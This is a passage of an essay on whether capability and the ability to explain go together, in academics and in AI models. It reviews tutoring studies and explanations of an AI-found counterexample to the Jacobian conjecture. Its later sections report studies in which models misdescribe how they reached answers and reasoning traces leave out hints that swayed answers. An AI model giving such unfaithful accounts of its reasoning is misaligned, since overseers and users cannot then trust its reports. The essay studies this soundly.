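If research and lecturing ability are unrelated, about 50 of the 100 best researchers in a group of 1,000 academics will lecture worse than the typical academic, and about 10 will be among the worst tenth of lecturers. If the correlation is 0.06 and both skills follow a bell curve, those numbers fall to 46 and 8. Even at Feldman's correlation of 0.12, the top 100 researchers include 42 below-average lecturers. The correlation would have to be about 0.5 to reduce that number to 16.

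Skycak writes that every science or engineering student can name several professors who are real experts but whose students learn little. He tutored one student whose analysis professor set abstract problems without giving simpler cases first. The professor took the class's silence as a sign that they understood, when they were too lost to ask anything. Skycak is probably right about the professors, but his observation doesn't show that expertise made them worse lecturers. For that, he would also need to count the undistinguished professors who lecture just as badly, whom people have less reason to remember because bad lecturing is less striking when the lecturer is obscure.

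Hattie and Marsh use the same arithmetic to argue that if research and teaching ability are unrelated, about as many academics should be good at both as are good at research alone. They were responding to some policymakers who had misread the zero correlation in their work as a reason to fund research and teaching separately, as if nobody could be good at both.

### How hiring can create a trade-off

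Suppose that 100 people apply to a department, and that research and lecturing are unrelated among them.

| | Lectures well | Lectures badly |
|---|---|---|
| Strong researcher | 25 | 25 |
| Weak researcher | 25 | 25 |

The department rejects the 25 who are good at neither and hires everyone else. Half of the 50 strong researchers it hires lecture well, as do all 25 of the weak researchers, who wouldn't have been hired otherwise. The two skills were uncorrelated among the applicants, but among the 75 people hired their correlation is −0.5, an effect statisticians call Berkson's paradox. Students who compare the two groups will conclude that research ruins people's lecturing, even though nobody's lecturing has changed.

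The effect can even hide a strong positive relationship. Suppose instead that 40 applicants are good at both, 40 at neither, and 10 at each skill alone, a correlation of +0.6. If the department again rejects those who are good at neither, 80% of its strong researchers and 100% of its weak ones lecture well, and the correlation among the people hired is −0.2. So the near-zero figures from real universities can't show how the two skills relate in people generally, because they cover only people who have got through graduate school and a competitive appointment.

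The same thing could happen with AI models. If a developer shelves any model that is bad at both solving problems and explaining things, the released models may show a trade-off between the two skills that doesn't exist across all the developer's models.

Selection creates a false trade-off between research and lecturing only when a department lets good lecturing make up for weak research. A department that hires only for research gets the 50 strong researchers, half of whom lecture well, and has no weak researchers to compare them with.

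Figlio and Schapiro worried that Northwestern might have denied tenure to many superb teachers because their research was weak. They found that assistant professors who left taught no better than those who were about to get tenure, and concluded that the bias was probably small. This doesn't address the kind of selection in the example, where the people the department turns away are worse lecturers than the ones it keeps. The comparison also can't detect selection that took place before anyone arrived at Northwestern.

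Another problem with studying only academics, according to Hattie and Marsh, is that many publish very little. Research output therefore doesn't vary much, and this alone pulls its correlation with teaching towards zero.

### Knowing how to teach a particular subject

If research neither improves nor damages lecturing by much, good lecturing must depend largely on something else. One candidate is pedagogical content knowledge, which the educational psychologist Lee Shulman described in *Those Who Understand* (1986). This is knowledge of how to teach a particular subject, such as which examples and analogies make an idea clear, which topics people find hard, and what misconceptions they start with. It differs from both knowledge of the subject and general teaching skills such as keeping a class quiet.

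For example, a pupil writes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. A research mathematician sees at once that this is wrong, since 2/5 is less than 1/2, but she may have no idea why anyone would write it. An experienced teacher knows that children often add the tops and then the bottoms, and that this method works for combining scores. A player who scores with one shot out of two, then one out of three, has scored with two out of five. The teacher can also expose the problem quickly by asking the pupil to add 1/2 and 1/2 the same way, which gives 2/4, or one half.

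Research in number theory doesn't teach anyone this. A mathematician could go through her whole career without seeing the mistake, unless she has children.

This kind of knowledge predicted pupils' progress better than knowledge of mathematics itself in the German study by Baumert and colleagues, which followed tenth-grade classes for a year. Teachers who knew more about teaching mathematics set tasks that demanded more thought and gave more help to struggling pupils, and the study suggests that this is why their pupils made more progress.

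The researchers didn't assign teachers to classes at random, so some of the difference may have other causes. Tenth-grade mathematics is also very different from a university lecture course. But the idea would explain why publications predict so little about teaching, and it fits one of the Air Force Academy results. Students of the more experienced calculus professors did worse in the introductory course and better in later ones, perhaps because those professors had learned which ideas give students trouble later. These professors also tended to have higher ranks and more doctorates, so experience may not fully explain the result.

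### What universities reward

A lecturer may also explain things badly because she has little reason to do it well. Palali and colleagues note that universities often promote people more readily for research than for teaching. This affects who becomes an academic and how academics spend their time. Figlio and Schapiro cite a study in which research performance was the main influence on salaries at research universities.

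Hattie and Marsh examined a university whose mission statement promised to link research and teaching. It gave annual awards for teaching and held dinners to celebrate research, but it had declined to create a prize for excellence in both. They also cited an economic explanation for the imbalance between research and teaching. A good paper has readers all over the world, while a good lecture benefits only the people in the room, and a colleague can usually take over a course more easily than a research programme. Hattie and Marsh made this point at a conference in England and noted that they had not been invited there from New Zealand and Australia because of their teaching.

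*The European research elite* (2025) suggests that success in research is strongly associated with preferring research to teaching. In its survey of academics in 11 countries, at most 2% of the top researchers in any country were mainly interested in teaching, and in most countries none were. The survey measured interest in teaching, so it doesn't show that top researchers teach badly. Some of them may also have come to prefer research because their universities rewarded it.

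Hattie and Marsh found that lecturers who spent more time on teaching didn't teach better. This is evidence against the obvious way incentives could damage lecturing, which is by taking time away from it. It doesn't rule out an effect of time, because someone who finds lecturing hard may spend all weekend preparing and still do it badly. But it suggests that giving a poor lecturer a lighter research load won't be enough.

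Northwestern offers better evidence that the terms of employment matter. In earlier work with a colleague, Figlio and Schapiro compared tenured and tenure-track professors with lecturers employed mainly to teach. Judged by students' later grades, about a fifth of the professors taught extremely badly, but very few of the lecturers did. The lecturers often work on three-year contracts, according to Conversable Economist's *measuring teaching quality in higher education* (2021), and most were on at least their second. Figlio and Schapiro presume that the university doesn't renew the contracts of lecturers who teach badly. Tenured professors who teach just as badly can keep lecturing until they retire.

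## Whether stronger models explain and teach better

AI models are easier to test as teachers than professors are. Researchers can have a dozen models teach the same material, assign learners to them at random, and include weak models, whereas hiring committees screen out weak candidates for professorships. Only a few studies have done this with human learners. According to *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026), most current research on AI tutors rates the tutor's replies and doesn't measure what students learn.

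### What people can do once the model has gone

Shi, Jimenez and colleagues tested the question most directly in a study of 118 people. Each participant talked through a coding or mathematics problem with a model and worked out a plan, then had to carry out the plan alone. Participants therefore had to rely on what they had taken in from the conversation, whereas with the model still available they could have copied a correct answer without understanding it.

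People generally did better after working with models that had higher benchmark scores, so on the whole the stronger models were also better explainers. But some models were well off this trend, and Shi, Jimenez and colleagues conclude that developers will have to work on explaining as a separate skill. Some of these outliers may be due to chance, since the 118 people were divided among several models, leaving few for each.

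Results can reverse once students lose access to the model. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with nearly a thousand high-school students. Free access to GPT-4 improved their work on practice problems but lowered their scores by 17% on a later exam taken without it. A version set up to act as a tutor and given verified solutions largely removed this harm. GPT-4's benchmark scores couldn't have predicted the difference, because both groups used GPT-4.

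*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) was a much larger study, with 2,383 students and questions like those in the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools. The students took a test in either mathematics or verbal reasoning, then spent an hour typing to one of 13 AI tutors, talking to an expert human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated videos. Afterward they took a second test with new questions that no tutor had seen.

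Students with AI tutors gained about 6 percentage points more than those who watched videos, or one and a half to two more correct answers out of 27. Human tutors did about as well as AI tutors, with an estimated advantage of 0.6 points (90% confidence interval −1.0 to 2.2). The evidence that the two were equivalent was stronger for mathematics than for verbal reasoning, where the study couldn't establish equivalence.

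The more expensive AI tutors produced little additional gain. GPT-5.5 Pro cost $21.24 a session, and Gemini 3.5 Flash produced a similar gain for about a twentieth of that. Gemma 4 31B, a lightweight model that anyone can download, cost 7 cents a session and met the study's standard for equivalence with human tutors.

This isn't strong evidence that all the models teach equally well. Students' gains varied widely (the standard deviation was about 16 points), and each AI tutor had roughly 150 sessions. Two tutors would therefore have to differ by nearly 4 points, more than half the total benefit of tutoring, before the difference could be distinguished from chance. The GRE is also easy for these models, so a student revising ratios probably doesn't need the abilities that GPT-5.5 Pro has and Gemma lacks.

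A stronger model may even be at a practical disadvantage if it replies more slowly. In the mathematics sessions, tutors that replied faster received more messages, students who sent more messages did more practice correctly, and those who did more practice gained more. These are only correlations, but a model that takes a minute over each reply uses up a lot of a one-hour lesson.

### When the model knows the answer and the person doesn't get it

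Medical advice shows how much information can be lost between a model and its user. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of patients and asked which conditions might explain the symptoms and how urgently the patient needed care. Some participants had to consult one of three models. The rest could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used a search engine or their own knowledge.

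The models did very well when they received the whole description directly, and much less well when a participant stood in between.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full description | Named one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Command R+ was the weakest model when tested alone but the most likely to mention a relevant condition to a real person. The margins of error in the second column are about six points either way, so the reversal may be due to chance, but the stronger models clearly didn't keep their lead in conversation.

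The participants then left about half of the correct suggestions out of their final answers. Fewer than 34.5% of those using a model listed a relevant condition, a smaller share than among people without one. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were right. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39% were right, which is barely better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. Apparently the conversations did little to help participants choose between the suggestions.

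The participants share the blame. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the person's first message left out necessary information. But patients also leave things out when they talk to doctors, and doctors ask follow-up questions. A model with enough medical knowledge to identify the symptom that would settle the matter has still failed to communicate if its replies don't include a question about that symptom.

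*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from a similar comparison. It analysed the answers 667 people gave to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with a model. People alone got 55.5% right. GPT-4o alone got 71% and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B got 39%, a gap of 32 points. Yet GPT-4o raised people's scores by 24 points and Llama raised them by 16, and these estimates were too uncertain to show a clear advantage for either model.

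The better model probably did help more, but by much less than its own scores would suggest. People still had the model while they answered, so learning is harder to separate from copying in this study than in the one by Shi, Jimenez and colleagues. Riedl and Weidmann do show that copying doesn't explain all of the improvement, since people improved even on questions that their model couldn't solve by itself.

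Being able to reply to the AI system seems to matter. In a second set of data, 1,621 people saw an AI system's recommendation with an explanation but couldn't discuss it. On every question that the system got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people working alone. This is discouraging for written explanations, because a good one should help the reader notice when the answer is wrong.

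How well a model communicates also depends on who is using it. Riedl and Weidmann scored people's messages for signs that the writer was considering what information the model had and what it still needed. People who did this more got better replies and better results, though they were no better at solving problems alone. Riedl and Weidmann suspect that people adapt to the model but the model does not yet adapt to them. The models in both studies date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions.

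### Tests of models as tutors

Most comparisons of models as teachers use a model as the judge. *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) is probably the best known. It took tutoring conversations by human teachers, stopped each one just before the teacher's turn, and had a model write the next reply. A small judging model then picked the better of this reply and the human teacher's. The judge was trained on earlier ratings to favor hints and questions over giving the answer away. In a separate check, it picked an expert teacher's reply over a novice's 84% of the time.

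| Model | Word problems solved | Replies preferred to the human teacher's |
|---|---|---|
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro (for tutoring) | 94% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B (for mathematics) | 88% | 6% |
| SocraticLM (for tutoring) | 73% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 61% |
| ScienceTutor (for tutoring) | 62% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% | 64% |

These numbers show little sign of the trade-off between expertise and teaching that Macina and colleagues describe. The correlation between the two columns is about −0.06, or +0.33 without Qwen2.5-Math. LearnLM solved the most problems and tied for the best replies. Neither correlation means much with only eight models, but a general trade-off shouldn't depend so heavily on one model.

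Qwen2.5-Math's 6% is also an imperfect measure of how well it explains. The judge marks a reply down for revealing the solution, and a model trained to solve problems will tend to write the solution out. That is bad tutoring for a twelve-year-old who needs to find her own mistake, but it could be a good explanation for an adult who wants to know how the problem works. A model's default behaviour also doesn't show everything it can do. GPT-4o's score rose from 50% to 82% when the prompt listed the behaviour the researchers wanted, such as asking guiding questions.

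In *From Solver to Tutor*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of teaching skills, including explanation, and still found that models specialised in mathematics did badly. They compared two versions of the same large model, Qwen2.5, one for general use and one trained further on mathematics. The general version solved 82% of multi-step problems and the mathematical one 83%. When their replies in tutoring conversations were compared with a set of reference replies, the general version had an average win rate of 58% and the mathematical one 31%. On the criteria for explanation alone, the win rates were 77% and 51%. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged the replies, and human experts who checked 300 cases agreed with about 90% of its judgements.

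In *EducationQ*, Shi, Liang and Xu (2025) used models as both teacher and student. The student, Llama 3.1 70B, first answered 1,498 questions at undergraduate to doctoral level and scored 47.7%. One of 14 teacher models, which could not see the multiple-choice options, then discussed each question with the student for five rounds, and the student answered again.

The best teacher was Llama 3.1 70B itself, which raised the score by 11 points. The much larger Llama 3.1 405B raised it by 6 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised it by 3.8 points, less than the 4.9 points from the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

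Shi, Liang and Xu repeated part of the experiment with two other students, and Llama 3.1 70B was the best of the three teachers for all three students. Qwen 2.5 gained 8.6 points when Llama 3.1 70B taught it and less than 5 when it taught itself. These results are evidence against the idea that a model simply learns best from a copy of itself. Human educators also read 50 pairs of conversations, each pairing one that had helped the student with one that hadn't. They preferred the same conversation as the evaluating model in 39 pairs, compared with about 25 expected from guessing.

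Tests from the second half of 2026 had similar results. Al Hannan, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation*, trained a small model to judge whether tutors find a pupil's mistake and give useful guidance. This model scored Gemini 2.5 Flash at 83%, ahead of the newer ChatGPT 5.5 Instant (81%), DeepSeek V4 Flash (80%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (74%).

*TrussTutor-Bench* covers a narrower skill and needs no judge, because a program can compare each model's verdict with a verified solution. Apostolakis and colleagues gave 13 models engineering problems about the forces in trusses, the triangular frameworks that hold up roofs and bridges. The models solved between 64.5% and 97% of them, and all were good at finding mistakes in students' work. But when a student insisted that her correct work was wrong and demanded to know where the mistake was, they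 gave in on 1.6% to 50% of the problems they had solved correctly themselves, depending on the model.

A model's problem-solving score only partly predicted how often it gave in, but the leading models solved problems and checked and defended the students' work almost perfectly. So the best solvers can also be the most reliable checkers. Nobody scored the text of the models' explanations, so the test doesn't show whether a student would have followed them.

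The newest models appear in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), which covers 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The researchers scored each model only on tasks it could complete alone, then had a teammate cause a problem. Scores fell by 20 to 47 points. The teammates were also models, and coping with a difficult colleague involves much more than explaining, so these results relate only loosely to communication.

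### Judges that like the wrong explanations

A model that judges explanations may share the preferences of the model that wrote them. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which this seems to have happened. Models wrote explanations of a strategy, other models rated them, and human learners tried to use them. The higher-rated explanations gave people no advantage over working out the strategy themselves. Short explanations by human experts, which stuck to the central rule, did help the people who had started out strongest. The models' explanations were longer and better structured, and the judging criteria did not penalize the extra complexity. The subgroup analysis was exploratory, but it is a reason to worry about relying on such ratings.

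Simulated learners can also be poor substitutes for real ones. Bean and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with models playing the patients. The simulated patients benefited more from the conversations than real people had, and their results were only weakly related to the real people's results. *EducationQ* uses a simulated student throughout, so its ranking of teachers may not hold for human students.

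In *ELI-Why* (2025), people playing the part of teachers read answers to "why" questions and decided whether each suited a reader at elementary school, high school or graduate school. They judged that GPT-4's answers suited the intended reader 50% of the time, compared with 79% for answers lay people put together, though GPT-4 surely knew more than the lay people about most of the questions. The Decoder's *The "curse of knowledge" means smarter AI models don't understand* reports that models also have trouble estimating which exam questions people find difficult.

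Even expert human ratings don't measure learning, though. *StudentBench* had 51 experienced tutors compare lesson plans by different models, and they clearly preferred some models' plans, especially those from Anthropic's Opus models. But the differences between models were much less clear in students' learning gains, and a different AI tutor ranked first in each of the exam's seven subject areas.

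### A counterexample that anyone can check

School exams and tutoring dialogues are very different from research. In July 2026, Anthropic's Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous old problem about polynomial maps. A polynomial map turns a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. The conjecture was that if such a map is reversible near every point, so that no two nearby points end up in the same place, then the whole map is reversible.

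Fable's map works on three numbers at a time and is reversible near every point, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). A patient student can confirm this by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the example with the proof assistant Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, dated July 20, the day of the announcement.

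So everyone could know that the answer was right, but almost nobody could see why. The mathematician Terence Tao discussed this a day later on his blog, What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). He wrote that the example looks like "a massive miracle", because for the map to be reversible near every point, over a thousand coefficients have to cancel, far more than the number one gets to choose.

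Tao's explanation, which builds on geometric ones that others had already found, starts from ordinary multiplication of polynomials. Multiply a linear polynomial by a quadratic one and the result is a cubic. Going backwards is ambiguous. The cubic (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), for instance, could have come from any of these:

- x − 1 times (x − 2)(x − 3)
- x − 2 times (x − 1)(x − 3)
- x − 3 times (x − 1)(x − 2)

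Three different inputs give the same output, so the multiplication as a whole isn't reversible. But suppose someone knows the linear factor was x − 1, or very close to it. If the cubic changes slightly, its roots move only slightly, and the one near 1 must still belong to the linear factor. So there is no ambiguity close to any starting point.

That is the main idea of the counterexample, but two steps remain. Doubling one factor and halving the other leaves the product the same, so Tao adds a condition that fixes their sizes. He also has to cut the problem down to three dimensions and show that what remains is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. He does this by calculation, and admits that he has no fully satisfying geometric reason why it works. He ends up with Fable's map, apart from trivial changes of variable.

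The formula shows none of this. A reader who has only the formula can be certain of the result but not know how to look for another. If she understands the multiplication, she can at least try the same trick with polynomials of higher degree.

On this evidence, it would be unfair to blame Fable for the missing explanation, because Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, chose to keep the announcement brief. He made it in a very casual post on X, which gave Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* its title. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen do blame the AI in *Jacobian Conjecture*, saying that AI systems in general, and this one in particular, don't explain their answers. Their own paper explains why certain combinations of variables appear in the formula but leaves the numbers in front of them as an open problem.

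This is too strong as a general statement about AI systems. Tao disclosed that he had discussed aspects of the problem with an AI chatbot and used it to confirm several calculations while writing his explanation. To find out whether Fable could have explained its map, someone would have to ask it for an explanation and show that to mathematicians who hadn't read Tao's.

### What a simpler proof shows about the first one

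People have also simplified an AI result other than the Jacobian example. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a basic problem in logic needs exponential time to solve. Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Those simpler proofs don't necessarily mean that the AI had explained its own proof badly.

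But people often simplify human proofs too. In 1978 Roger Apéry proved that the sum of the reciprocals of the cubes, 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + 1/64 + …, is irrational, using formulas that seemed to come from nowhere. Frits Beukers published a much shorter proof the following year. The first proof of a result is usually clumsy, and people who work on it later have the great advantage of knowing that a proof exists.

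If a simpler proof uses new ideas, as Beukers's did, then the original author missed them, which has more to do with capability than with communication. If it presents the same argument in a better order, with the motivation put back, then the original was badly written, at least for those readers. Tao's post is closer to this second case, but there was no explanation by Fable to compare it with.

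The speed of the simplification is no better as evidence. It came within days, while Beukers's took a year, but far more people were watching this time, and they had AI models to help them.

Complaints from people who tried to read the original are better evidence, since they don't depend on what anyone wrote later. Dana Moshkovitz's verdict on the Unique Games paper and the editor's verdict relayed by Melissa Lee are both complaints of this kind. But they are only two complaints about a very large release, and people are less likely to comment on a paper that reads well. A fair test would give mathematicians AI and human papers of similar difficulty, hide who wrote them, and then ask questions about the arguments.

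There are also favorable reviews, such as Moshkovitz's review of Astra's answer to her question. But more of them are about explanations someone asked for than about papers a model wrote unprompted.

Models may also be good at putting other people's knowledge into words. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), GPT-4o replied to students' mistakes with or without guidance on how expert tutors think. Guidance from interviews with expert tutors raised the replies' average score by 0.47, while guidance that GPT-4o wrote from example tutoring conversations raised it by 0.72. Like the surgeons who left out most of their decisions, the tutors may have been unable to say everything they did, while GPT-4o could infer it from the transcripts. But GPT-4o also applied the guidance, and it may be unusually good at following instructions it wrote itself.

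### Whether teaching costs anything in solving

Training a single model to teach and measuring the change in its problem-solving is a better test of a trade-off than comparing different models. Two groups have done roughly this with Qwen2.5-Math 7B, the model that did so badly in *MathTutorBench*.

After SocraticLM was trained on tutoring conversations, its replies improved from 6% to 39% on *MathTutorBench*, but the share of word problems it solved fell from 88% to 73%. This looks like a trade-off between tutoring and solving problems.

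Shi, Ren and colleagues started from the untuned version of the same model and trained it on 150,000 of their own tutoring dialogues mixed with ordinary conversations. Their model scored 37% on tutoring, compared with 24% for the standard Qwen2.5-Math, and solved 77.5% of the multi-step problems, compared with 76.1%. SocraticLM therefore probably lost problem-solving ability because of its particular training, not because learning to teach makes such a loss unavoidable.

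Both experiments improved a model's teaching and then measured how well it solved problems. The concern about expert-level systems is the reverse, that making a model better at solving problems will make it worse at explaining. The closest test of this is the comparison between the two large versions of Qwen2.5. The version with mathematical training was a much worse tutor, but it scored only one point higher on problem-solving in the same benchmark. Because it was barely more capable, its worse tutoring seems to come from specialisation rather than from greater ability.

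These results best support the mildest of the three claims about separation, that capability and communication correlate imperfectly. In the studies by Shi, Jimenez and colleagues and by Riedl and Weidmann, stronger models tended to help people more, but by less than the models' own scores would predict. The claim that a single system can be strong in one and weak in the other also holds, at least for Qwen2.5-Math as a tutor. For a system at the frontier of research, the evidence for that claim is still mainly a few readers' experience of a few papers. No study here shows that a model must explain worse to solve more problems.

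## Whether a model can say how it reached its answer

Tao studied the formula and worked out why Fable's counterexample succeeds. Asking Fable how it found the map would help only if a model can describe how it reached its answer. People often can't do this; Polanyi's cyclist, for example, follows a rule she couldn't state. Models may plausibly have the same kind of tacit knowledge, because their skills lie in billions of weights, and a model can learn to get answers right without learning to describe what those weights do.

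### Adding 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, uses two paths in parallel to add 36 and 59 when it answers without written working.

When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the rough size of the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives a result near 92. The other path works out only the last digit. Like many people, the model has memorised the addition table for single digits, so it gets 5 from the 6 and the 9. Together, the two results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

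At school, children learn to add the 6 and the 9 first, write down the 5 and carry the 1. They can't finish the tens until they have added the ones. The model's rough path doesn't depend on the ones result, and nothing in the two paths corresponds to carrying.

The researchers then asked the model, "Briefly, how did you get that?" It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. They traced how it had produced the 95 in this conversation and found the same two paths, so it hadn't switched to the school method.

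Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to add and learned to explain addition through different processes. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, most of which presumably describe carrying. It learned to add because training adjusted its weights to produce correct answers, without anyone choosing the method.

The comparison with human experts fits only partly. A driver who changes gear without thinking could once talk herself through it, but the model's method for adding was probably never expressed in words. The surgeons who taught from memory left out steps they took, while the model described steps it hadn't taken, so readers can't spot the error by looking for gaps in its account.

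The question was a little ambiguous, though, because "How did you get that?" is often a request to justify an answer. Someone who added 36 and 59 by rounding might also describe carrying if she thought the other person wanted a proper method.

### How the researchers could see the two paths

Anthropic's researchers can read every number inside their model, but the numbers mean little by themselves because a single artificial neuron usually does several unrelated jobs. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained 30 million "features" to substitute for the model's neurons. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word or a type of sum.

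To find out what the addition features did, the researchers gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which ones activated each feature. With one number on each axis, a feature for sums near 92 makes a diagonal band, and a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 makes a regular grid of dots. They then traced which features strengthened or weakened which others, and kept only the connections that mattered most to the answer.

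The resulting diagram describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about the real model. To test it, the researchers changed features inside the real model and watched the output. In one test, the model had to supply the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36, and the same 6-plus-9 feature was active. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for 9 plus 9, the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998. Since 9 plus 9 ends in 8, this is strong evidence that the feature supplies the last digit.

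The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. The experiment shows that a model can misdescribe how it reached its answer, but not how often this happens.

### A wrong report can be a good lesson

The model's reply described its own working falsely, but it was much more useful to a child who wants to learn to add than the truth would have been. The two-path method works only if the rough estimate is within 5 of the right sum. An estimate of 89, for example, would give the wrong answer of 85, because that is the nearest number ending in 5. Training has tuned the model's weights to make good enough estimates, but a child has no such help. Carrying needs only the table for single digits, works for numbers of any length, and lets her check each line.

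*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that a genuine self-report needs a causal connection to the process it describes. A lesson can explain an answer without any connection to how the model reached it. For example, Tao explains why the map in the Jacobian counterexample works without making any claim about how Fable found it, and readers don't need to know that to understand the mathematics.

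Other readers do need the true history. Someone deciding whether to rely on a coding agent's work needs to know which tests it really ran. A mathematician looking for the next counterexample might also learn from the real search, including the failed attempts.

### What reasoning traces leave out

A reasoning model does much of its working in a written trace, which should leave less of it hidden. If the model writes "carry the 1" and uses that 1 in the next line, the trace shows a step it actually took. But the trace may still leave out something that influenced the answer.

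To test whether a model reports what influenced its answer, researchers usually ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning trace acknowledges the hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) used six kinds of hint in this test. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than the others.

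Young ran a similar test on 12 models that anyone can download, most of them newer, using 498 questions. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer, and models switched to it about 10,300 times. Their traces acknowledged the hint in 70% of these cases. The rate varied with the kind of hint and by model, from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

| What the hint told the model | Traces that acknowledged it |
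|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 36% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 54% |
| Data attached to the question lists this option as the answer | 70% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 78% |
| This option comes from an answer key obtained without permission | 79% |

The higher rates in Young's study don't show that models had become more open since Chen and colleagues' study. DeepSeek-R1 appears in both studies, and its acknowledgement rate was 75% in Young's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge counted a broader range of statements as acknowledgement, and that the model itself may have changed. A different judging procedure raised the overall rate from 70% to 83%, so comparisons within a study are more reliable than any single figure.

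Across the twelve models in Young's data, those that answered more questions correctly without hints also acknowledged hints more often, with a correlation of about 0.7. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but we would expect a negative correlation if capability harmed communication.

More recent models also do not always record what influenced their answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. Every model was less likely to record its decision to follow a user's preference when it learned of the preference through a tool than when it learned of it from the user's message. This is a concern for long jobs, where much of a model's information comes from tools.

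Most users read the final answer and never see the full trace. Using a rough keyword count, Young found that about 88% of traces mentioned the hint but only 29% of final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), found that in 55% of the answers that followed a hint, the trace mentioned the hint but the final text didn't. In another 12%, neither mentioned it.

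When the hint appears in the trace, tacit knowledge can't explain its absence from the answer, because the model had already put it into words. This case is closer to that of the surgeons who could describe more of an operation once an interviewer questioned them. But questioning seems to work less well on models. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that inserting reasoning into models' traces reliably changed their answers, but the models rarely acknowledged this influence when asked. Qwen3-235B acknowledged it about 71% of the time when the inserted reasoning was plausible, but only 18% when it was extreme.

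These omissions are more harmful than the false story about carrying, where the answer was right and the explanation taught a sound method. In Young's experiments, a reader could get a tidy argument for a wrong answer and never learn that the answer came from a remark about a Stanford professor.

### Whether models have an inside view

Even an accurate self-report may be a good guess that an outsider could have made. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of this, which compared models' stated judgements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with the probabilities the models gave to the sentences. A model's statements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

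*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined two kinds of experiment that had seemed to show self-knowledge in models. In one, models predicted labels that researchers had calculated from the models' internal activity. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers predicted the labels just as well from the input text alone, so the models may not have needed to consult their internal activity.

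In another kind of experiment, researchers add a pattern that represents some concept to a model's internal activity and ask whether it detects anything, which some models do. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activity alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with the concept. Llama 3.1 70B often classified these trials as internal tampering too. It may have been detecting that something was odd without identifying where the oddness came from.

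Singh and colleagues point out that psychologists have had the same trouble with people, who often make up explanations of their own behaviour and believe them. An expert's account of how she solved a problem may therefore also be a reconstruction.

Evidence of self-knowledge is better in simpler cases. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), researchers trained models to make decisions for fictional characters according to hidden preferences. After enough training, models could report the preferences accurately, though nobody had trained them to. The internal computations for deciding and reporting were also more similar in the accurate models than in the inaccurate ones. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) found a causal link between changes to a model's internal state and what it reported. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the evidence as a whole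 "mixed". Stating a learned preference is also a much smaller task for a model than recounting how it found a proof.

### Putting experts' know-how into words

Models may be better at describing other people's know-how than their own. GPT-4o wrote better replies to pupils' mistakes with guidance it had drawn from expert tutors' conversations than with guidance from interviews with experts (see the previous section). *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* also tested whether such guidance helps people.

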